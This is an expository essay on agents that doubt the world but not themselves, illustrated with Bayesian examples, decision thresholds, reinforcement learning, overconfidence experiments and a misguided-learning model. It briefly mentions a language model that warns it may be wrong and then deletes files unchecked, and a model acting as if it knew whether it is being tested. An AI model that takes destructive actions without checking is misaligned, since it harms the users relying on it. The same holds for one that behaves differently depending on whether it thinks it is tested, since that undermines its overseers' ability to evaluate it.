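# Agents that doubt the world but not themselves

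## What it means to doubt the world but not oneself

An agent, whether a person, a robot or a program, acts on beliefs about its surroundings and about itself, such as where it is, how well it sees and what it is trying to achieve. Many agents are tentative about their surroundings but treat the facts about themselves as settled. One example is the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi, which broke up in March 2016. According to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by Japan's space agency, JAXA, the satellite's control software calculated that it was rotating when it was not. The software then discarded correct readings from the star tracker, an instrument that works out orientation from the positions of stars, because they differed from its own estimate by more than one degree.

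### Credence, updating and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Suppose one in five of a radiologist's patients has a tumour, so her credence that the next one does is 0.2. She looks at the scan and sees a tumour. How much her credence should change depends on how well she reads scans. She reports a tumour in 80% of the patients who have one and in 10% of those who do not. Out of 100 patients, 20 have a tumour, and 16 of those get a positive reading. Of the 80 who have none, 8 also get a positive reading. So 16 of her 24 positive readings are correct, and her credence should rise to 0.67. This step is called updating. The new credence is the old one conditional on what the agent has just learned.

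Calibration is the match between credences and frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes it as a curve that maps each credence $x$ to the objective probability $y$ that a proposition is true when the agent believes it to degree $x$. A calibrated agent has $y = x$ everywhere. If the radiologist is calibrated, about 67 of every 100 patients for whom her credence in a tumour is 0.67 have one.

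All of this depends on the figures of 80% and 10%, which are facts about her, not the patient. Suppose her eyesight has got worse, and she now reports a tumour in 50% of the patients who have one and in 40% of those who do not. Then 100 patients produce 10 correct positive readings and 32 false ones. After each positive reading she still puts the probability of a tumour at 0.67, but only 24% of these readings are correct. Her arithmetic is sound and she has taken the scan into account, but she has assumed that she still reads scans as accurately as before.

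### The asymmetry defined

The radiologist's error rate is a self-parameter, a quantity that describes the agent and affects outcomes. Whether the patient has a tumour is a world-parameter, and so is a colleague's skill. An agent that is unsure about both itself and the world has a joint belief, which assigns a credence to every combination of self-parameter and world-parameter values. The table compares a radiologist who thinks she is equally likely to read scans well (80% and 10%) or poorly (50% and 40%) with one who is sure she reads them well.

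| | Unsure of herself: before | After a positive reading | Sure of herself: before | After a positive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, reads well | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Tumour, reads poorly | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| No tumour, reads well | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| No tumour, reads poorly | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

The radiologist who is unsure of herself ends with a credence of 0.39 that there is a tumour. Her credence that she reads poorly also rises from 0.50 to 0.64, because poor readers report tumours more often. Her self-assured colleague ends with a credence of 0.67 that there is a tumour and learns nothing about how well she herself reads.

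In symbols, let $w$ stand for the world-parameters, $s$ for the self-parameters and $e$ for the evidence. An agent that doubts both computes

$$P(w \mid e) \propto \sum_s P(w, s)\, P(e \mid w, s),$$

which averages over the ways the agent itself might be. An agent that is certain that $s = s_0$ computes $P(w)\,P(e \mid w, s_0)$ instead. The sum has collapsed to a single term. This is the asymmetry: the belief about $w$ is spread out, the belief about $s$ is not, and the agent may handle everything else by the book.

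A position in metres and an error rate in per cent have no common scale, so we can't directly compare how "spread out" they are. It is more useful to compare each spread with the errors the agent actually makes.

### Three forms of self-certainty

Self-certainty means treating a self-parameter as known. An agent can do this by putting all its probability on one value (a point mass), leaving the parameter out of its model, or giving it too narrow a distribution. Evidence can help much more in some of these cases than in others.

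With a point mass, the model includes the self-parameter but assigns all the credence to one value, as in the right-hand half of the table. Updating multiplies the credence in each value by how well that value predicted the evidence, then rescales, so a value that starts with zero credence stays at zero. Even if biopsies overturned a thousand of the radiologist's diagnoses, her credence that she reads scans poorly would still be 0. She would have to attribute the record to bad luck or bad biopsies. If the value she is sure of is false, her model is misspecified, meaning it gives the true value no probability, so no amount of data can lead her to it. Someone has to revise the prior, because updating cannot correct it.

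An omitted variable is harder to spot, because the agent has no credence about itself to inspect. A radiologist who thinks "the scan shows a tumour", and never "I read the scan as showing a tumour", has in effect set her error rate to zero without considering it. Theoretical models of agents can make the same omission. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about rational agents, illustrates it with Alexei, who plays a video game from outside. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent, also leaves itself out. It spreads its credence over every computable environment, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it appears in none of them. The survey calls such agents "dualistic" and contrasts them with Emmy, who, like every real agent, is part of the world she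 reasons about and too small to hold a full model of it.

An agent that tracks its prediction errors may notice that they are too large or all in the same direction, which can reveal that its model omits a variable. But updating only shifts credence among the hypotheses already in the model, so somebody has to add the missing variable. Until then, because none of the hypotheses includes the agent itself, the agent has to account for the errors by changing some belief about the world.

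Too narrow a spread is the mildest of the three. Every value keeps some credence, but values far from the favoured one get much less than they should. Psychologists call the general fault overprecision. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* defines it as a belief distribution narrower than reality suggests it should be, and *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, describes people who concentrate too much probability around their favoured answer. Evidence can still correct this fault, but slowly. Suppose the radiologist does read poorly, but starts with a credence of only one in a thousand that she does. Each false alarm is four times as likely from a poor reader as from a good one (40% against 10%), while each healthy patient she correctly clears is weaker evidence the other way (60% against 90%). If she learns the true outcomes, she needs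 about 22 healthy patients, on average, to reach even odds that she reads poorly. Starting from one in a million, she needs about 44, and starting from zero, no number is enough.

That calculation assumes that the outcomes reach her and that she keeps them. Hitomi's one-degree rule discarded exactly the readings that could have corrected the estimate. The calculation also assumes that she can use the outcomes to distinguish her own failings from the state of the world, which is not always possible. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) describes learners whose models include the truth as a possibility but who still settle on a false division between their own baseline and the world's response to their actions.

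### What the asymmetry is easily confused with

The closest concept is general overconfidence, which Moore and Healy divide into overestimation (a student thinks she got five answers right but got three), overplacement (she wrongly thinks she beat the others) and overprecision (someone gives far too narrow a range for the length of the Nile). None of these requires a contrast between self and world, and the error about the Nile concerns only a river. The asymmetry is a relation between two parts of one agent's belief, and it can hold even in an agent that underrates itself. A radiologist who is certain that she reads scans poorly, when in fact she reads them well, is as sure about herself as her boastful colleague, and she will give good scans too little weight. Moore and Healy recognize this combination when they ask that measures of overconfidence allow for people who are too sure that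 they did badly.

Self-certainty can also be correct. The term describes how sure an agent is about itself, whether or not it is right, and a radiologist who is sure that she reads scans well may read them well. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can take the position of its base as given, and modeling doubt about it would only waste computation. Being surer about oneself than about other people is not a fault in itself either. Moore and Healy's theory starts from the premise that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's. If that is so, the evidence supports being less certain about others. Self-certainty becomes a problem when it exceeds what the evidence supports, or when a self-parameter changes after the agent has stopped checking it.

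Taking a risk proves little about whether someone is overconfident. A climber who correctly puts her chance of a bad fall at one in fifty, and goes up anyway, accepts the risk without any false belief about herself. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes the same point about young people, whose riskier choices may come from a greater tolerance of risk.

How confident an agent sounds is weak evidence of whether it doubts itself. A surgeon can sound certain and still count the instruments twice, and a language model can warn that it may be wrong and then delete files without checking them. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) notes that research on metacognition has long distinguished monitoring one's knowledge from controlling the behaviour that follows. The better test of self-certainty is whether evidence about the agent would change what it concludes and does. An engineer can often check this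 in a robot's stored probabilities, but observers of people and language models have to infer it from stated confidence and conduct, which can be inconsistent.

### Descartes and the reply from introspection

The classic version of this asymmetry is in the second of René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes supposes that everything he sees is false, that nothing he remembers ever existed, and that he has no senses and no body. He still cannot doubt that he exists, because no deceiver, however powerful, could make him nothing while he thinks that he is something. "I am, I exist" is therefore true every time he thinks it. He then extends this certainty to how things seem to him. He may only be dreaming of light and noise, but it cannot be false that he seems to see and hear them. Next he considers a piece of wax, which loses its smell, shape and hardness near a fire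 but is still the same wax. He infers that he knows the wax through his mind and not his senses. Any judgment he makes about the wax is therefore better evidence for his mind than for the wax, and he concludes that he grasps nothing more easily or clearly than his own mind.

Descartes' certainty about himself is narrow. After concluding that he exists, he immediately admits that he does not yet know what he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* explains that he can infer his existence from "I think" but not from "I am walking", because he might be dreaming that he has legs. He also doubts his own reasoning. The encyclopedia interprets the evil genius who may be deceiving him as fundamentally a way to doubt his own mind, which might be so badly made that he goes wrong even about two plus three. He cannot help assenting to such a truth while he attends to it,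 but the doubt can return once his attention moves on. Commentators still disagree about whether "I exist" escapes this doubt. At most, then, Descartes established his existence and his present thoughts, which does not support a robot's certainty about its position or a doctor's certainty about her judgement.

Even claims about one's present thoughts are open to attack. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that Descartes had it "quite backwards". Schwitzgebel is quite sure of the stacks of paper on the desk and much less sure of the visual experience of looking at them. Most people say that they see a wide stretch of a desk sharply at any one moment, but the eye resolves fine detail only within one or two degrees of the centre of gaze, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel suspects that people glance at each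 part of the scene, find it clear, and conclude that the whole scene is clear at once. Most people who keep their gaze on one point and attend to the surroundings withdraw their first report. Even if the first report was right and the withdrawal was the mistake, introspection has still failed, because the same people relied on it both times.

Disagreement also suggests that people judge their own experience less reliably than they judge the world around them. At a 2002 seminar for philosophers of mind, after a week on the subject, seventeen participants held that thinking has an experience of its own beyond images and feelings, and eight denied it. Nobody disagreed about whether there was a table in the room. Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that real differences in experience explain the split, because the participants' bodies and behaviour are so alike.

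Schwitzgebel grants that "I am thinking" cannot be false when someone thinks it, but adds that this kind of infallibility is easy to achieve. "I am speaking" is true whenever anyone says it aloud, and that doesn't show that the speaker is a good observer. Dreams, which Descartes used as a reason to doubt the senses, also give reason to doubt introspection, since a dreamer might judge that she is having an experience of red when she is not having one.

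The argument covers only conscious experience, not position or skill, and Schwitzgebel concedes that people are seldom wrong about a sharp pain or a bright red object straight ahead. But Schwitzgebel also suggests that people grow confident about their inner lives because nobody ever corrects them. The same should hold for any self-parameter on which an agent rarely gets feedback, so we can't presume that an agent knows itself better than its surroundings.

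### What an agent may be wrongly sure of

- Position: a robot or spacecraft may treat its own estimate of where it is, or which way it points, as better than the instruments that contradict it.
- Date and situation: a language model, which learns from text collected up to some cut-off, may answer as though no time had passed since then, or as though it knew whether it was in a test or in real use.
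- Competence: an agent may overrate its chance of success at a task, which *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) investigates by asking AI coding agents to estimate their own.
- Choices: an agent may take its coming action as settled, or as standing outside the world it is predicting, although for an agent like Emmy, as *Embedded Agency* observes, the action is just another fact about the environment.
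- Reasoning: a pilot at 10,500 feet may trust a fuel calculation, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, although the thin air at that height can impair judgement before the pilot notices anything.
- Values: an agent may pursue its goal as certainly the right one, when whoever specified the goal did so in terms that do not fit the world.

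## How certainty about oneself leads to overconfident action

### The threshold for acting

An agent that can either act or hold back needs some minimum chance of success before acting makes sense. Suppose success gains it $G$, failure costs it $L$, and holding back changes nothing. If the chance of success is $p$, acting is worth $pG - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

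With equal stakes the threshold is one half. If failure costs nine times what success gains, it is 0.9.

A restaurant robot can carry a tray of glasses to a table. It earns 1 for a delivery and loses 9 for a dropped tray. The delivery succeeds if the floor is clear, which it is 95% of the time, and the robot's grip holds. Half the robots of this make have a grip that always holds, and the other half have one that holds 80% of the time. The robot has no evidence about which kind it is, but it assumes that its grip is perfect. It puts its chance of success at 0.95, expects to earn $0.95 - 0.05 \times 9 = +0.50$, and sets off. Across all such robots the grip holds 90% of the time, so the real chance of success is $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ and the real average is −0.45. The robot allowed correctly for the floor, but its mistake about its own grip made it expect a gain from an action that loses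 on average.

The same mistake would be harmless if the gain from success equaled the loss from failure, because 0.855 and 0.95 are both well above the threshold of one half. Self-certainty changes what an agent does only when the true and believed chances of success fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which is most likely when the loss from failure is large.

Exams that penalise wrong answers also pose this choice, as do the paid contracts that researchers have offered to language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions for these models state the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose 9. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer on those nine scores no worse than an abstention, so $L$ and the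 threshold are both zero, and a model maximises its score by always guessing, however unreliable it estimates itself to be.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small language model to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. But at a threshold of 0.9, it should have been right at least 90% of the time. Following the threshold guarantees that accuracy only if the model correctly estimates its chance of being right.

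### What a test of oneself is worth

Suppose the robot can test its grip on an empty tray before deciding, and the test reveals which kind of grip it has. A robot that considers both kinds equally likely estimates its chance of success at 0.855 and, without the test, stays put and earns 0. With the test, half the time it learns that its grip is perfect, so it carries the tray and earns 0.50 on average. Otherwise it learns that its grip is poor and stays put, since carrying the tray would lose 1.40 on average. The test is therefore worth $0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.25$ to it.

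The robot that is sure of its grip expects the test to confirm its belief. It would carry the tray either way, so it sees no value in the test. If it took the test and heeded the result, its real average would rise from −0.45 to +0.25, a gain of 0.70, which is almost three times what the doubtful robot gains from the test.

| What the robot believes about its grip | Chance of success it expects | Carries the tray untested? | Real average untested | What it would pay for the test |
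|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1.0 | 0.95 | Yes | −0.45 | 0 |
| Certainly 0.9 | 0.855 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Even odds of 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.855 | No | 0 | 0.25 |

The middle row shows a robot that has the right average and is certain of it. It avoids the losses, and on a single untested attempt it behaves exactly like the doubtful robot. But it sees no point in the test, so it never finds out that half the time it could have carried the tray at a profit.

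The general result follows from the definition of the value of information, which is the expected value of the best choice after seeing the evidence minus the value of the best choice now:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a, e)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a).$$

Here $a$ is the action, $U$ the payoff and $e$ the evidence. For an ideal agent $V$ is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. It is positive only if some result would change the choice. Suppose $e$ bears only on a self-parameter, and the agent is already certain of that parameter's value. Then no result can change its beliefs, so the best action is the same after every result and $V = 0$. If checking lowers the payoff even slightly, such an agent will not check its work, ask for a second opinion or test itself, unless it expects to learn something about the world by doing so. The off-switch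 game, a model of a robot deciding whether to let a human stop it, applies this conclusion to an agent's values.

The robot that is sure of its grip will still pay for information about the floor. It calculates that a perfect forecast of whether the floor is clear would raise its expected earnings from 0.50 to 0.95, so it would pay up to 0.45 for one. With the forecast, it walks only on clear floors, where its grip really holds 90% of the time. At that rate it breaks even on average before paying for the forecast, so whatever it paid is a net loss. An agent can thus investigate its surroundings at length and still lose money because it didn't investigate its own abilities.

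A robot can decide to skip a test of its grip without being completely certain that the grip is perfect. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower cut-off, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. The robot's credence that its grip is perfect has similar cut-offs. If testing lowers its payoff by 0.1, the robot should test when that credence is between 0.20 and about 0.93. A robot that is 95% sure its grip is perfect will therefore skip the test, which is the right choice given its beliefs.

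*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to language-model agents, which have to weigh what they might learn by exploring further against the resources it would use. Its method estimates how likely different states of the world are and gives the agent those estimates to use in deciding. This should help the agent better judge when to explore the world, but it would lead the agent to test itself only if the estimates also covered its own reliability.

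### Why self-doubt is not pessimism

In the tray example, doubt makes the robot more cautious, but it can also make an agent bolder. Consider a task of 100 steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that knows it succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 completes the task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Another agent thinks it equally likely that its success rate per step is 98% or 100%. Its average per step is also 99%, but its chance of finishing is

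$$\tfrac12 (0.98)^{100} + \tfrac12 (1)^{100} \approx 0.57.$$

If success and failure have equal stakes, the first agent should decline the task and the second should accept it. The second agent will never fail if it is the flawless kind, so its failures occur only if it is the other kind. In that case it will probably fail at some point, but further failures make no difference because the task is already spoiled.

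The agent that doubts itself also learns from its early steps. If it fails once in rehearsal, it learns that its rate is 98%. After 50 successes in a row, its credence that it is flawless rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and its chance of completing the remaining 50 steps is 83%. The agent that is certain of 99% learns nothing from the same run and puts the chance for the remaining 50 at 61%. If it belongs to a population split between the two kinds, it will abandon tasks it should finish.

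### The cliff-walking task

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has an example in which the agent's only failing is its own random behaviour. The agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17.

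Nine times in ten, the agent picks the move it currently rates best. Otherwise it picks one of the four directions at random, so that it keeps exploring. Sutton and Barto compare two methods for learning the value of each move. Both add the reward just received to an estimate of what will follow, but they estimate this differently. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next move, as though the agent will always make it. SARSA uses the value of the move the agent actually makes next, even if it is random. Near the edge, some random moves go over the cliff, which lowers SARSA's estimates for the edge squares.

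On each square beside the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling, because it moves randomly one time in ten and a quarter of those moves take it over. The edge route has eleven such squares, counting the start, where a step to the right is fatal. The chance of at least one fall is about $1 - 0.975^{11}$, or 24%, and slightly more if random moves keep the agent there longer. The edge route saves 4 points over the top row and risks about 100, so by the threshold rule it is worth taking only if the chance of getting across exceeds 96%, and that chance is about 76%.

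Q-learning learned the edge route and kept falling off it, while SARSA learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. In Sutton and Barto's graph, Q-learning settles at roughly −50 points per attempt and SARSA at roughly −25. Q-learning is right about the grid, but its values are correct for an agent that never moves at random, and this agent still does. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods converge on the edge route. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives a similar example of a household robot whose best route passes close to the top of a flight of stairs, which is dangerous while the robot is still exploring.

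SARSA accounts for its own slips without any explicit belief about itself, such as a variable for how often it slips. The slips affect its estimates through experience, so it has to fall a few times first, at least in simulation. This makes it a poor way for a real robot to learn about stairs.

### People betting on themselves

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied the same kind of choice in people. In each round, the members of a group decided separately whether to enter a market with room for a stated number of entrants. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and the remaining entrants each lost $10. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on how well people did on puzzles or a trivia quiz, which they took after making their decisions. If five more people entered than the market had room for, the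 entrants as a group broke even.

More people entered when skill decided the ranking. The difference was largest in sessions where participants had volunteered knowing that their pay would depend on skill, and entrants in the skill rounds of those sessions lost money on average. Participants also forecast how many people would enter, and many entered even though their own forecasts implied that the average entrant would lose money, so underestimating the number of entrants did not explain the losses.

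The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra have shown that extra entry alone does not prove that people judged the market well and themselves badly, even though it looks that way here. Suppose half of all people are good at trivia, and everyone who is good has passed an earlier quiz, as have four-fifths of the rest. Then 90% of people have passed, and each of them should believe, correctly, that their chance of being good is five in nine, so they would rather bet on their skill than on a coin toss. Benoît and Dubra therefore look at profits instead of entry, and in the sessions without self-selection the entrants made money even when their payoffs depended on skill.

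The losses among the volunteers are harder to explain away. Camerer and Lovallo attribute them to "reference group neglect", meaning that people who signed up because they were good at trivia forgot that the others had signed up for the same reason. That is partly a mistake about the competition, so the experiment is only moderate evidence of certainty about oneself. The sample was also narrow. Danková and Servátka note in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019) that most sessions consisted entirely of men.

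People who bet on their own answers have no competitors to consider. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) asked 55 people 30 general-knowledge questions with four possible answers each. Participants stated how likely each of their answers was to be right, then chose between betting on it and entering a lottery with that chance of winning. Someone who was 75% sure could bet on the answer or draw from a bag in which 75 of the 100 chips won. A person who cares only about the chance of winning should be indifferent between the two.

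People's preference for betting on their own answers over a lottery depended on how much they thought they knew. Participants playing for money chose to bet on their answers 29% of the time when their stated confidence was 50% or less, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or more. In a repeat of the experiment, people who were about 75% sure still bet on their answers 70% of the time when the lottery's chance of winning was six points better. The paid participants had been 60% confident on average and right 47% of the time. Most of the excess confidence was at the high end, where they were most willing to bet on their answers.

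In a later experiment, Heath and Tversky picked 23 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about football and ignorant about politics, or the reverse. The students predicted 40 games and election results, then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: one in their strong subject, one in their weak subject and one lottery. They ranked the strong subject first 56% of the time, even though those bets would have won least often, at 60% compared with 64% for the weak subject and 69% for the lottery.

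Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, 68 students priced bets that paid $15 if a statement was true, such as that New York is more than 2,500 miles from San Francisco. Other students priced bets on the opposite statement. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the bets are worth an average of $7.50 each. The students offered an average of $7.12 on familiar subjects and $5.96 on unfamiliar ones. The higher price applied to both sides of the same question, so greater confidence in one answer cannot explain it. Heath and Tversky suggest that people who feel competent expect credit if they win and can blame bad luck if they lose. On that account, people like betting on themselves for reasons besides the odds, which becomes expensive when they also misjudge the odds.

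Experience does not reliably correct overconfidence. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) gave 410 people up to nine rounds of easy anagrams. Those who solved two-thirds could leave with €10 or try a harder level. Failing that level cut the prize to €4, while passing raised it to €14 and opened a final level worth €26. For someone who planned to stop at €14, going on made sense only with at least a 60% chance of passing. Even if passing had guaranteed the €26, it would have taken at least a 27% chance. Among the slowest third of participants, 102 qualified after nine rounds of seeing how slow they were. About 55 of them went on, and 5 passed, or about 9%.

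Lévy-Garboua and his co-authors instead trace overconfidence to doubt. In their model, people are unsure of their ability, so they give weight to imagined evidence against whatever they have concluded so far. Someone who rightly expects to fail therefore becomes more optimistic. If the model is correct, overconfident action can also come from handling self-doubt poorly.

### When overconfidence pays

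Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, describe conditions in which overrating oneself spreads through evolution, which should have removed the trait if it were always this harmful. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth $r$. If only one claims it, that one takes it and loses nothing. If both do, they fight, both lose $c$, and the stronger takes the resource. Each sees the rival's strength with a random error and its own strength with a fixed bias $k$, which is positive for the overconfident. Each claims the resource whenever it believes it is the stronger.

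In simulations with normally distributed errors, overconfidence takes over once $r/c$ exceeds about 0.7. Below that, underconfidence takes over, and accurate self-assessment survives only at the point where the two balance. If a fight harms the winner a fifth as much as the loser, overconfidence spreads from a ratio of 0.45. Overconfident individuals gain because a stronger rival sometimes misjudges them and stays away, and because they don't walk away from fights they would win. The advantageous bias grows with the error about rivals, but only up to a limit. An individual that claims everything, whoever the rival is, does worse than a moderately overconfident one.

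The result depends heavily on the model's rule for claiming, which ignores the stakes. Suppose $r = 3$, $c = 1$ and the rival is certain to claim. The winner of a fight then gains 2 and the loser loses 1, so an individual should fight if its chance of winning is above one third. An individual that correctly puts its chance at 40% should therefore fight, but under the model's rule it retreats because it believes the rival is stronger. Overconfidence makes up for the missing calculation. Johnson and Fowler similarly describe it as a simple shortcut that makes individuals behave as if they had weighed the expected outcomes. An agent that already compares its chance of winning with the threshold $L/(G+L)$ does not need the shortcut, and if it also inflated that chance, it would count the size of the prize twice.

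The model also assumes that individuals are uncertain about their rivals but not about themselves. Johnson and Fowler add random error to an individual's assessment of its rival but only a bias to its assessment of itself, reasoning that individuals have full information about themselves. They point out that where the error is placed doesn't affect the mathematics, since only relative strength matters. But no individual in the model is unsure of its own strength or able to test it before a fight. The model therefore compares accurate with inflated self-assessment, and doesn't show how either would fare against an individual that checked its strength first.

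## Blaming the world for one's own errors

An agent that acts repeatedly can learn from its results. But if it is certain of something false about itself, it has to explain a bad result by something else, usually the world or other people. This is misattribution, in which an agent explains its own error with a false belief about something outside itself. Schiaparelli, a European lander that crashed on Mars in 2016, misjudged its altitude in this way, but misattribution is easier to follow in an agent that has time to act on its mistake and learn from the results. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows that such an agent's own data can lead it steadily away from the truth, even if it starts with a correct view of the world.

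### A farmer who overrates her skill

Suppose a farmer's harvest $q$ depends on her skill $a$, the richness of her soil $\phi$ and how densely she plants, $e$. The right density equals the richness of the soil, and she loses half a unit for each unit she is off:

$$q = a + \phi - \tfrac12 |e - \phi|.$$

The farmer's skill and soil are both 10, but she is certain that her skill is 12. She sees the harvest, but not the soil or the loss from planting wrongly. The example leaves out luck, and she judges the soil by her latest harvest alone.

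She starts with the right density, 10, and harvests 20. She expected 22 because she believes her skill is 12. Since she doesn't question her skill, she concludes that the soil is poorer than she thought. If it is $x$ poorer, it yields $x$ less, and she has also planted $x$ too densely, which reduces the harvest by another $x/2$. The shortfall of 2 implies $1.5x = 2$, so she lowers her estimate of the soil to 8.67 and plants at that density next year. This is too sparse for the real soil, and her harvest drops to 19.33. She expected 20.67, so she lowers her estimate again.

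| Skill she is sure of | Year | Density planted | Harvest expected | Actual harvest | Soil she infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 10 | 22 | 20 | 8.67 |
| 12 | 2 | 8.67 | 20.67 | 19.33 | 7.78 |
| 12 | 3 | 7.78 | 19.78 | 18.89 | 7.19 |
| 12 | Eventually | 6 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 11.33 |
| 8 | 3 onwards | 11.33 | 19.33 | 19.33 | 11.33 |

Her belief about the soil is too low by 1.33, then 2.22, then 2.81. The error approaches 4, twice the size of her error about herself, and by then she is losing 2 units a year. The loss comes from acting on what she learns. If her landlord had fixed the density at 10, her belief would have stopped at 8.67 and she would have lost nothing.

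A farmer who is certain that her skill is only 8 also misjudges the soil at first, and by more. Her first harvest is 2 better than she expected, so she raises her estimate of the soil's richness to 14, which is much too high. When she plants at the density for soil that rich, she harvests 18 instead of the 22 she expected, so she lowers her estimate. It settles at 11.33, which is still 1.33 too high, and she loses 0.67 a year.

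The two cases differ because planting at the wrong density always lowers the harvest. The farmer who overrates herself blames low harvests on poor soil, and planting for poor soil lowers the next harvest, which seems to confirm her belief. The farmer who underrates herself attributes her good harvest to rich soil, but planting for rich soil also lowers the next harvest, which counts against her belief.

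If each unit of error in planting density causes a loss of $k$ instead of one half, with $k$ below 1, a farmer who overrates her skill by $\Delta$ ends up misjudging the soil by $\Delta/(1-k)$ and loses $k\Delta/(1-k)$. With $\Delta = 2$ and $k = 0.75$, the error is 8 and the loss is 6. So the more planting density matters, the further she ends up from the right one. A farmer who underrates herself by $\Delta$ misjudges the soil by $\Delta/(1+k)$ and loses $k\Delta/(1+k)$, which is never more than half of $\Delta$.

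### The general result

In the full model, output in period $t$ is $Q(e_t, A, \Phi)$ plus random noise that averages zero, where $e_t$ is the agent's action, $A$ is its true ability and $\Phi$ is the true value of an external factor. Output rises with both $A$ and $\Phi$, and the best action is higher when $\Phi$ is higher. The agent knows the function $Q$, starts with an accurate prior about the external factor, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action it expects to produce the most output in that period. Its one mistake is being certain that its ability is $\tilde a$, when its true ability $A$ is lower.

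Write $e^*(\phi)$ for the best action when the factor is $\phi$. An agent that believes in $\phi$ takes that action, and its average surprise is

$$\Gamma(\phi) = Q(e^*(\phi), A, \Phi) - Q(e^*(\phi), \tilde a, \phi).$$

The first term is what the agent gets on average, and the second is what it expects. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, given some limits on how sharply output can respond, the agent's belief converges with probability 1 to the value at which the surprise is zero. That value is below the truth, and further below it than the belief of an agent that must keep a fixed action at or above the best one.

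The proof also requires that the best action not rise with the agent's ability. The farmer meets this condition because the right density depends only on the soil. A manager deciding how much work to delegate also meets it, since a more capable manager should delegate less, and a manager with more capable staff should delegate more.

The spiral can occur even if the best action rises with ability, provided the action depends much more on the factor. Overconfidence is harmless in the long run only if ability and the factor affect the best action through a single combined quantity. Suppose a team's output depends on one member's effort and the team's total ability. A member who overrates herself by 2 will underrate the others by 2, get the total right and choose the right effort. In statistics, being unable to tell two causes apart normally hinders learning, but here it protects the agent because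 the second error exactly cancels the first.

Once the belief has settled, experience gives the agent no reason to doubt itself. Its predictions are right on average, and the noise in its past results has the distribution it should have. The farmer who believes the soil's value is 6 could still discover that something is wrong by planting at a density of 10 for a year. She would expect 16 and get 20, and no value for the soil is consistent with both that harvest and the 18 she gets at a density of 6. But she is now sure of both the soil and her skill, so she expects to lose 2 units on the trial and learn nothing from it.

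She may also give up too early. At the end of the spiral she expects 18 a year from the farm, so she would leave it for a job worth 19, although the farm yields 20 when planted properly. Overconfident people have a reputation for persisting too long, and in the model they can do so at the start, but later their pessimism about the task can outweigh their confidence in themselves. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that such an agent will move from one task to the next, blaming something new each time, and that this slows its learning about its own ability.

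Because a fixed belief about ability may seem unrealistic, an extension of the model has the agent start out unsure of its ability and observe both the output and its own share of the credit. It sees that share as larger than it is, much as married couples claim shares of the housework that add up to more than 100%. The agent becomes certain of an inflated ability, and its belief about the factor ends up the same as in the basic model. So doubting its ability doesn't prevent the agent's error if it assumes that it judges its own contributions fairly.

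### Tests of the theory

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, gave 171 men in Bonn a task with the same structure. Each man took an IQ test and estimated his rank in it. He then had four attempts to guess a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess he saw a score that rose with his true IQ rank and with the hidden number, and fell with the distance between his guess and the number. His rank corresponds to the farmer's skill, and the hidden number to the soil. Participants had tables showing which combinations of rank and number fitted each score, so they could blame either one without doing algebra.

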